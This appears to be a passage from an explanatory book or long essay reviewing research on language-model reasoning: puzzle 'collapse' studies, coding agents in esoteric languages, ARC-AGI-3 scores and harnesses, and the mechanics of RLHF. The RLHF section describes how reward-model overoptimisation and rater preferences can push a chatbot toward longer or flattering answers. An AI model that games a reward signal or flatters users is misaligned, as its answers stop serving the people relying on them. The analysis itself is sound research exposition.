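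Even when the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size on both the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a method, not just finding one. The checkers result is weaker evidence because that algorithm involves trying moves and backing out of dead ends, which leaves most of the searching to the model.

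Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. He made three main objections:

- The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit in the space the models had. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only 12 or 13 disks. Some models also cut their answers short, with a remark that the pattern continued.
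- The river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures.
- Models did very well when he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks instead of the 32,767 moves themselves.

The objection about the river crossing was right, and the revised Apple paper limits that puzzle to five pairs and the Tower of Hanoi to 12 disks. But the models had already failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, well within the output limit, and the river crossing with three pairs, which is solvable. Lawsen accepts that the models failed before reaching the limit and suggests that they misjudge how long their answers can be. Such a misjudgment can't explain an illegal move in the first fifth of an answer.

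The program is also less impressive than it sounds, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model can write the program from a pattern learned in training. Lawsen says he ran too few trials for a firm result, but he does show that a model can give the method for a puzzle whose moves it can't list. That may be good enough in ordinary use, since a computer can run the program.

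Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested some of these explanations by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the model had reached, so no single answer was long. The model still failed from about eight disks. They conclude that output limits weren't the whole problem and that the puzzle itself was too complex for the model. The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow. Eight disks still take 255 moves in total, and mistakes could accumulate as before because nobody corrected them along the way, whereas the system that made a million moves without an error used voting to choose each one.

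Their results on the river crossing were quite different. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for as many as 100 pairs, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The longer puzzle was easier because it repeats a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. No such routine works with five pairs and a boat for three, so a solver must search for one of very few safe sequences. The test covered only one model and ten trials of each puzzle, but the contrast is large.

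"Collapse" thus covers at least two problems. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models mostly lost track while carrying out a method they knew, while in the hard river crossings they couldn't find a solution. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not fail at the same puzzle sizes.

### New combinations in models trained from scratch

Nobody outside the company that built a commercial model knows exactly which puzzles were in its training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models on artificial data, so they knew which combinations of steps were new to the models.

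The data used two simple operations on strings of letters. One is a shift cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the model learns to write the intermediate string before the answer.

The models were right 100% of the time on combinations they had trained on. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four combinations, leaving out the one that moves the first letter to the end twice. The model had trained on both operations many times, but it got only 0.01% of the new problems completely right. It wrote the working correctly and then gave the wrong answer.

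Wrong working can also come with a correct answer. When a model had trained on only one order of the two different operations and the test reversed that order, all its answers were right but all its working was wrong. The model had followed the order it knew, and its answers were still right because these operations give the same result in either order, turning APPLE into CCYRN.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, sometimes adding or removing letters to get back to four. Strings this short leave little room for errors to accumulate, so the failures come from the unfamiliar length.

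Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound on how badly a model can do on unfamiliar problems. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test problems, and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $m$ training examples. $B$ is the largest possible error on one example, and $\Delta$ measures how much the two sets of problems differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound rises as the training and test problems become less alike. It is only an upper limit on the expected error, so a high bound allows for failure on new problems but doesn't show that a model must fail.

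One objection to the experiments is that their results may not apply to models trained on much of the internet, since the models tested were trained on only a few operations and strings of one length. If every training example has four letters, the rule "the answer has four letters" fits the data as well as any other. A large model's training data contains many examples of people combining methods in different ways, so the model may have learned something general about combining them.

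Zhao and colleagues anticipated part of this. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, fine-tuned two existing ones, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and found a similar pattern, so size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. But these results don't address the point about variety, because the fine-tuning used the same narrow set of problems.

The models generally learned the missing combination quickly when it made up only about 0.015% of the examples in further training. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that success depends on having seen similar patterns. It also suggests that the models had already learned most of what they needed and required only a little more training to combine it.

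Models can also handle longer problems if they learn to use their steps to operate a tool. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained state space models, which compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size, to use an external memory as a tool. The models then solved logic problems with 1,000 linked parts, far larger than those in their training. The same approach extended much less far beyond the training examples on the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the length of the answer.

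## What happens when a chatbot meets an unfamiliar language or game?

Zhao and colleagues knew exactly what was new to the models they built, but those models were much weaker than a leading chatbot. To test leading chatbots on unfamiliar tasks, researchers have to find tasks that are rare in public text, or invent tasks and keep them private. Two such tests from 2026 use obscure programming languages and games that come without instructions. They are especially useful because the best models at first failed them badly, then within months solved most or nearly all of the tasks.

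### Five languages that almost nobody uses

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invented as curiosities or challenges rather than for practical work. A program in the Shakespeare language looks like the script of a play, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub listed about 685,000 projects under the topic Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare. AI companies also have little commercial reason to train models on these languages.

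Brainfuck is the easiest of the five to explain, because it has only eight commands. A program works on one cell at a time in a row of cells, each holding a number that starts at zero. The commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, `+` and `-` raise or lower the number by one, `,` reads a character, and `.` prints one. Square brackets repeat the commands between them until the current cell holds zero.

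Sharma and Chopra print a short program that one model wrote when asked to add two numbers:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

Suppose the user types 23, meaning 2 and 3. The program then does the following:

1. `,` reads the "2" and stores its character code, which is 50, in the first cell.
2. `>,` moves to the second cell and stores the code for "3", which is 51.
3. `[<+>-]` adds one to the first cell and takes one from the second, over and over, until the second is empty. The first cell now holds 101.
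4. `<.` goes back to the first cell and prints the character whose code is 101, which is "e".

The addition is right but the answer is wrong, because the program has added character codes instead of numbers. Putting 48 minus signs before the final `.` would make it print "5". Even then it would work only for single digits with no space between them and a total below ten. The actual problem includes sums such as −50 and −25, so a correct program has to recognise minus signs, put digits together into numbers, and take the result apart again for printing. Python has all of this built in, and two short lines are enough:

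`a, b = map(int, input().split())`
`print(a + b)`

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the five esoteric languages, with full documentation in the prompt, the five models tested scored between 0% and 11.2%. The top score was nine problems out of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in four directions across a grid. GPT-5.4 reached that score only when it was given its test results and could revise its program up to five times. No model solved any of the 60 problems above the easiest level in any of these languages.

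Putting three worked examples in the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the scores they list average out to an even smaller gain. The low scores are also puzzling, because the three examples listed for each language are easy problems from the test itself. A model could apparently have scored 3.8% by copying out the answers, yet most scores were lower.

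GPT-5.4 failed in different ways in different languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it mostly wrote valid programs, but many did the wrong thing, for instance because they were off by one cell. In the other three languages, at least 70% of its attempts failed before running. The worst results were in Whitespace, where every model scored zero. The models kept adding visible characters, such as the marks that chatbots usually put around code, and the interpreter (the software that runs the program) rejected them.

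### The same problems with an interpreter and files

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems. An agent here is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and feedback. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in one session. It could run programs any number of times and keep files from one problem to the next. It had three submissions per problem and learned only how many of six hidden tests its program had passed.

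The researchers left out Unlambda, the fifth language, because its interpreter was too slow. The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved in the other four.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
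| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 solved at most nine problems in any one language in the first study, but here it missed one out of 320. The change in Whitespace scores is the easiest to explain, because an agent can write a short script that produces exactly the right spaces and tabs, whereas a chatbot had to type them straight into its reply. The earlier zeros are therefore weak evidence about whether the models could work out the programs.

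In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. For example, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand to add two numbers, but it failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that passed all six tests.

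The generator helps because Brainfuck has no variable names. Someone writing it by hand has to remember that, say, cell 7 holds the minus sign and the program is at cell 12, and one misplaced `>` makes the code after it act on the wrong cells. In Python, the agent can name each cell, write a function that moves to it, and reuse that function in the next problem.

When Sharma and colleagues barred the models from using generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. The generators didn't have to be written in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

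The two studies together show how GPT-5.4's score in a single language grew as its working conditions improved.

| Conditions for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only, one attempt | 2 |
| Up to five revisions after seeing test results | 5 |
| Unlimited test runs and saved files, but no generators | 29 |
| The same, with generators allowed | 79 |

The studies also differ in other ways, such as how much feedback the model got on its submissions, so the middle step in particular is only a rough comparison. It still suggests that practice with an interpreter accounted for a good part of the improvement, even without going through Python.

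Weaker agents couldn't use these conditions as well. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on what Opus 4.6 had done: write a generator, build reusable parts, test them, and regenerate code instead of patching it. With the advice, GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 5 Brainfuck problems to 8, Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 12, and Haiku 4.5 fell from 4 to 3. The researchers then added a small library of working Python code for tasks such as assigning cells and printing numbers, but no solutions to the problems. With the library, Sonnet solved 64 problems and GPT-5.4 mini 53, but Haiku solved only 7.

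Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini thus seem to have had more trouble building the tools than thinking of building them. GPT-4 had a similar difficulty with base nine in 2023, when it usually knew the rule but couldn't apply it reliably. Haiku had even more trouble, since it couldn't put the parts together even when it had them. When the researchers varied the number of test runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Opus improved in both languages, but Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout.

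### Novel reasoning or a detour through Python?

A sceptic could say that the strongest agents made an unfamiliar problem familiar by solving it in a language that is very common in their training data, and never learned to think in Brainfuck. The fall to 27 and 29 problems supports this. So does the method they used, because every compiler is a program that produces another program, and textbooks on compilers are surely in the training data.

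But a good human programmer would also use a generator. Hardly anyone would write 24,500 characters of Brainfuck by hand, and using a generator wouldn't be cheating if the task were to get a working program. The prompt didn't suggest this method, so the agents had to notice that writing by hand was going badly, work out what the generator should do, and test its parts against the interpreter until they worked. They combined known procedures in a new way, which counts as novel reasoning.

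Writing a program that generates Brainfuck may be less new than it looks, because the training data may include such programs. Sharma and colleagues recognise this. They claim only that the languages were far rarer in training than ordinary ones, not that they were absent, and that the agents had to adapt to them during the session.

Another objection is that these languages are hard for people too, so failure at them is weak evidence of how machines differ from us. Sharma and Chopra did not test human programmers, but one of the two wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only an interpreter and the documentation given to the models. This shows that those problems are solvable, but it was one person, who had helped design the test, and nobody reported how long it took. A fair comparison would also give the models an interpreter, as the second study did.

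Difficulty could still explain the low scores. Sharma and Chopra reply that it can't, because AI systems do well on far harder problems, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad. But an Olympiad problem is hard because it takes insight, while a Brainfuck program is hard mostly because it takes hundreds or thousands of bookkeeping steps, any of which can go wrong. Many mathematicians are good at the first and bad at the second, and an AI system can be too.

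The second study also gives a reason to doubt that rarity was the main problem. Brainfuck has by far the most public code of the four languages tested, yet the six agents averaged only 35% in it, compared with about 84% in Whitespace. If scarce training data were decisive, they should have done better in Brainfuck. How awkward a language is to write must also matter a great deal. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that separating the two causes would require inventing a small language and training models on different amounts of it.

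### Games without instructions

The agents in these studies had a manual for each language and a clear statement of every problem. ARC-AGI-3 gives its players neither. It is a set of 135 games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded and which tests whether AI systems can handle new kinds of problem. The player can press a few buttons or click, and has to work out what these actions do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones add rules.

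When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people with no training had solved every game, while every leading model scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% and Opus 4.6 0.25%, although both could solve most or all of the problems in strange programming languages when they had a manual and an interpreter.

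These percentages are easy to misread, because they don't give the share of games solved. For each level, the score compares the number of actions $a$ that the model used with the number $h$ used by a human player:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The human player is the second-best of ten people who tried the game for the first time. A model that takes twice as many actions as this player gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. Later levels count more toward the total score than early ones.

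The squaring gives a slow success almost as low a score as a failure, so a low score can understate how much a model understood. But the squaring can't explain scores as low as 0.3%. The foundation planned to stop models once they had used five times as many actions as the human player, and a level finished at that limit is worth 4%. Models that scored well under 1% must have left most levels unfinished.

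### How two models misread the games

In May 2026 ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines how two newer models failed. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. The analysis covers 160 recorded games and the models' explanations of what they were doing. The foundation's staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had AI tools compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

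The most common failure was seeing an effect without working out the rule. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had noticed that one button turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined them into a plan and scored zero.

The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and used its actions to test ideas that made sense only in Breakout.

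Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions without working out how the game worked. It played as if a click teleported its character, and the level was easy enough for this to work. The second level needed the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets until the attempt failed.

A model that mistakes a new game for Breakout makes much the same error as one that gives the seven-crossing answer to the riddle about the farmer with the bigger boat. The game should be harder to mistake, since its feedback shows the player that the ball isn't bouncing, but the models often failed to revise their theory. People compare new games with old ones all the time, and doing so is a mistake only when the player keeps acting on the comparison after the evidence contradicts it.

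The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to produce the right idea but less likely to stick to it. In a game built around mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then moved on to ideas from Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

These findings describe the failures but don't show how often each one occurred. A model's stated reasoning may not be the cause of its actions. GPT-5.5's explanations also came from a separate run in which it was asked to describe its thinking, because the scored run didn't return any.

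### From less than 1% to 62.7%

Scores soon rose. Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (24 July 2026), and finished five public practice games that no model had beaten before. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

A score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human player, or from matching the human on some levels and failing at others. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but beating it still puts Astra ahead of most people who tried these games.

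The newer models also play in a way that addresses the most common failure from May. Astra wrote down a game's workings as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 put games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. This looks a lot like what the coding agents did with Brainfuck. In each case the model translated an unfamiliar problem into a notation it already handled well, and did most of its reasoning in that notation.

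### What the harness keeps between moves

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, in a run that cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. The two runs used the same model and test but different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

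If you forgot your thoughts after every move in a game and had only a notepad, you would repeat experiments. You may have written "the red button turns the bucket" but not that you suspected the bucket had to face left, or why you had ruled out three other ideas. Because the score counts actions, every repetition would worsen your score.

OpenAI had already made this argument about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company reported that Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions. With its reasoning kept and old material summarised, Sol scored 38.3% across the test by OpenAI's own measurement. OpenAI describes this as a tripling, so its starting figure must have been higher than the official 7.8%. Many reports in September nevertheless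 compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models were tested under different conditions. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did this. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score in the standard harness with reasoning set to the maximum. Retaining earlier moves evidently improved Astra's score more than extra reasoning about the next move did.

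A harness can also supply some of the reasoning. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness built by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. People had worked out how to play the known game and put their solution into the harness. The adapter used with Astra contains no such knowledge. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the settings and costs are reported.

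Astra's standard score is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because all the models are tested the same way. The 99.9% is a better measure of whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and they still have to reason for themselves.

The same may apply to other models, though the evidence is weaker. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, written by the makers of a toolkit for building agents, claims that score for Opus 5. The model's official score is 30.2%, and no independent tester has confirmed the higher one. Later results also suggest the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026), gives a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter, and 72.56% for the winner of a separate competition for purpose-built systems.

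### Did developers train models for such games?

Scores rose from 0.4% to 62.7% within months. Models may have become better at reasoning about anything new, or companies may have trained them on games of this kind once the format was public. The official score comes from games that the foundation doesn't publish, so a model can't simply have memorised the solutions. But it could have practised on hundreds of similar games and learned habits such as testing each button once, watching for a counter, and expecting the next level to add a rule.

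Anthropic hasn't explained the jump in Opus 5's score. The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike its predecessors, was in development after ARC-AGI-3 came out, and that reinforcement learning on similar puzzles is a plausible cause. OpenAI was clearly following the test too, since it investigated Sol's low score in July. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which fits either explanation.

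The best available evidence comes from Witness, a set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning made and keeps private. Companies can't have trained on these games, though they may have trained on similar ones. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

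Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. A model that names the rules before its first move must be drawing on games it was exposed to earlier, because it has had no chance to explore this one. A trained pattern for exploring puzzle games would then explain part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3. It is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a general habit of exploring doesn't supply the rules of an unpublished game. Witness is one person's test, with few published details, and the comparison covers Opus 5 but not Astra, so we don't yet know how much of Astra's score depends on such practice.

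## What does training on human ratings reward?

If practice on similar games helped models with ARC-AGI-3, it could do so because a program can check whether a player has finished a level. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 instead got most of their reinforcement learning from people's preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF gives an answer a high score if people would probably like it, even if it is wrong.

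### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a politer version of "Your dog kept me awake again. Do something." The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A is "I'm sorry to bother you, but your dog's barking kept me awake again last night. Could you do something about it?" Answer B is "I hope you're well! Your dog is such a lively neighbour." A rater picks A because B leaves out the complaint.

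The reward model takes the request and one answer and returns a single number, $r$. Its training loss on this comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would choose the first answer. If the rater chose A, and the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training reduces the loss over many thousands of comparisons, so the scores come to reflect whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones.

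Only the difference matters. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so no particular score means "correct".

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, four to nine at a time. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the people whose rankings they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other people 70% of the time.

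### From a score to a chatbot

Training then adjusts the chatbot to raise the average value, over the answers it writes, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities the chatbot gives that answer before this stage of training and now. The average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ over the chatbot's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that movement.

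Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the chatbot has become 20 times as likely to write answer A as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the penalty is 0.3 and A is worth 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Now suppose a gushing third answer scores 1.5, but the chatbot has become 20,000 times as likely to write it. The penalty is then 0.99, so this answer is worth 0.51, less than A.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, varied the strength of the penalty and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people thought were worse. The penalty also limits how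 much training narrows the chatbot's range of answers.

With unlimited training, the best possible chatbot under this formula would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training on human ratings multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. An answer the starting model almost never writes can therefore become common only if it scores far above the alternatives.

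The same formula shows how a mild preference among raters can become near-constant behaviour in a chatbot. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that opens by praising the question to the same answer without the praise. A reward model that matches them exactly will score the answer with praise higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal chatbot multiplies the odds of praise by about 58. These numbers are invented and real training stops short of the ideal, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

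### Why summaries and letters are easy to rate

A rater can read a short post and two summaries in about a minute and see which summary left out the main point, even if they couldn't write a good summary themselves. The same goes for spotting a change of tone in a short letter.

Ratings also carry information that next-token prediction lacks. Stiennon and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. If a reference summary reads "The council delayed the vote", training penalises a model for putting probability on either "postponed" or "cancelled", while a rater will object only to "cancelled".

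Stiennon and colleagues tested the method on Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on human comparisons to the writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model, also tuned on comparisons, received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the writers'. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

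Some of this gain came from the tuned models writing longer summaries, and adjusting for length cut their preference rate by about five percentage points. The reward model's scores favoured length more than people's judgments did. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. But the scores also depended on content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

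The Reddit summaries were also easy to beat, since the writers were summarising their own posts for strangers. The researchers couldn't afford to collect an equally large set of carefully written examples, so the experiment doesn't show that training on comparisons works better than training on good examples that take the same effort to collect.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Of the requests used to train the reward model, 46% were for new text, 11% for ideas, 7% for rewriting and 4% for summaries. Given this mix, the raters were mostly judging writing when they preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt.

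On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, the tuned InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters could catch these errors by reading. InstructGPT still missed false premises in some questions and sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple ones.

### Was it the ratings or just the instructions?

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared ten models on news articles in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, and concluded that instruction tuning matters more than size for summaries. Their study is the best-known evidence for this. Instruction tuning means training a model to carry out requests, using example answers, human feedback or both. The table gives some of their ratings for CNN and Daily Mail articles. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that raters found true to the article,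 and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred the sizes of the tuned models from the models' names.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | None | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Five | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Tuned GPT-3, 350 million parameters | None | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
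| Tuned GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | None | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |

Without examples, the small tuned model beat an untuned one 500 times its size. In one failed summary, the untuned model followed a paragraph about an expensive handbag with the question "What is the main idea of the article?", as if writing a school worksheet.

In the second row, five examples in the prompt closed most of the gap without any change to the model's parameters. GPT-3 could evidently already summarise a news article, but it lacked a clear sign that it should do so and then stop.

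Zhang and colleagues then paid freelance writers for better summaries and found that raters preferred the freelancers' summaries and the large tuned model's equally often. The model copied much more of the source text, in runs averaging about 12 words, compared with about 2 for the freelancers. One rater who had also written summaries for the study preferred the model's 57% of the time, even though they paraphrased heavily in their own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human feedback may exploit this difference between what people reward and what they would write, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of the example answers.

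*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found that most of the 19 newer small models it tested summarised about equally well before and after instruction tuning. The untuned versions were often more faithful to the facts. The exception was the Llama 3.2 family, whose untuned models included too many details. One possible reason for the change since 2023 is that newer models' pretraining data contains many more instructions and chatbot answers, though the study didn't test this.

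### Does tuning add ability?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned version 74.0%. The report concludes that the model's ability in exams came mainly from pretraining.

Tuning did change GPT-4's calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers a probability of 80% each, about 80 of them will be right. The base model came close to this on a set of multiple-choice questions, and tuning made it significantly worse. However, some information about accuracy survived tuning. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence the tuned GPT-4 stated in its answers, when asked, was much better calibrated than the probabilities inside the model.

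Tuning also improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that have a tempting wrong answer, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the tuned model was much better. Human feedback seems here to have weakened the model's tendency to favour familiar phrases, an effect McCoy and colleagues later measured with ciphers. OpenAI notes, though, that it hadn't checked whether the tuning data contained questions from the test.

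*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, the boldest version of the claim that tuning adds little. Under this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. The researchers trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 requests with good answers, without any reinforcement learning.

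Raters then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 requests. They judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and those of an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF 65% of the time. LIMA's tuning data included no conversations, but 45.2% of its replies in 10 test conversations were excellent. Adding 30 conversations to that data raised the share to 76.1%. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model to converse, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

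The results are weaker evidence about reasoning. The examples Zhou and colleagues print are requests for things like parenting advice, a recipe and a comedy routine, where a good format is a large part of a good answer. Members of the team wrote most of the test requests and some of the training examples, and the two groups of writers had been in contact. The 43% score counts ties, so raters preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases.

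Later researchers have questioned what the hypothesis means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier studies showed only that simple methods can do part of what tuning does, and didn't measure how much of the change is superficial. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), supporters have used three different arguments: that tuning needs few examples, that it needs to change few parameters, and that a good prompt can replace it. The paper attributes these differences to vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result.

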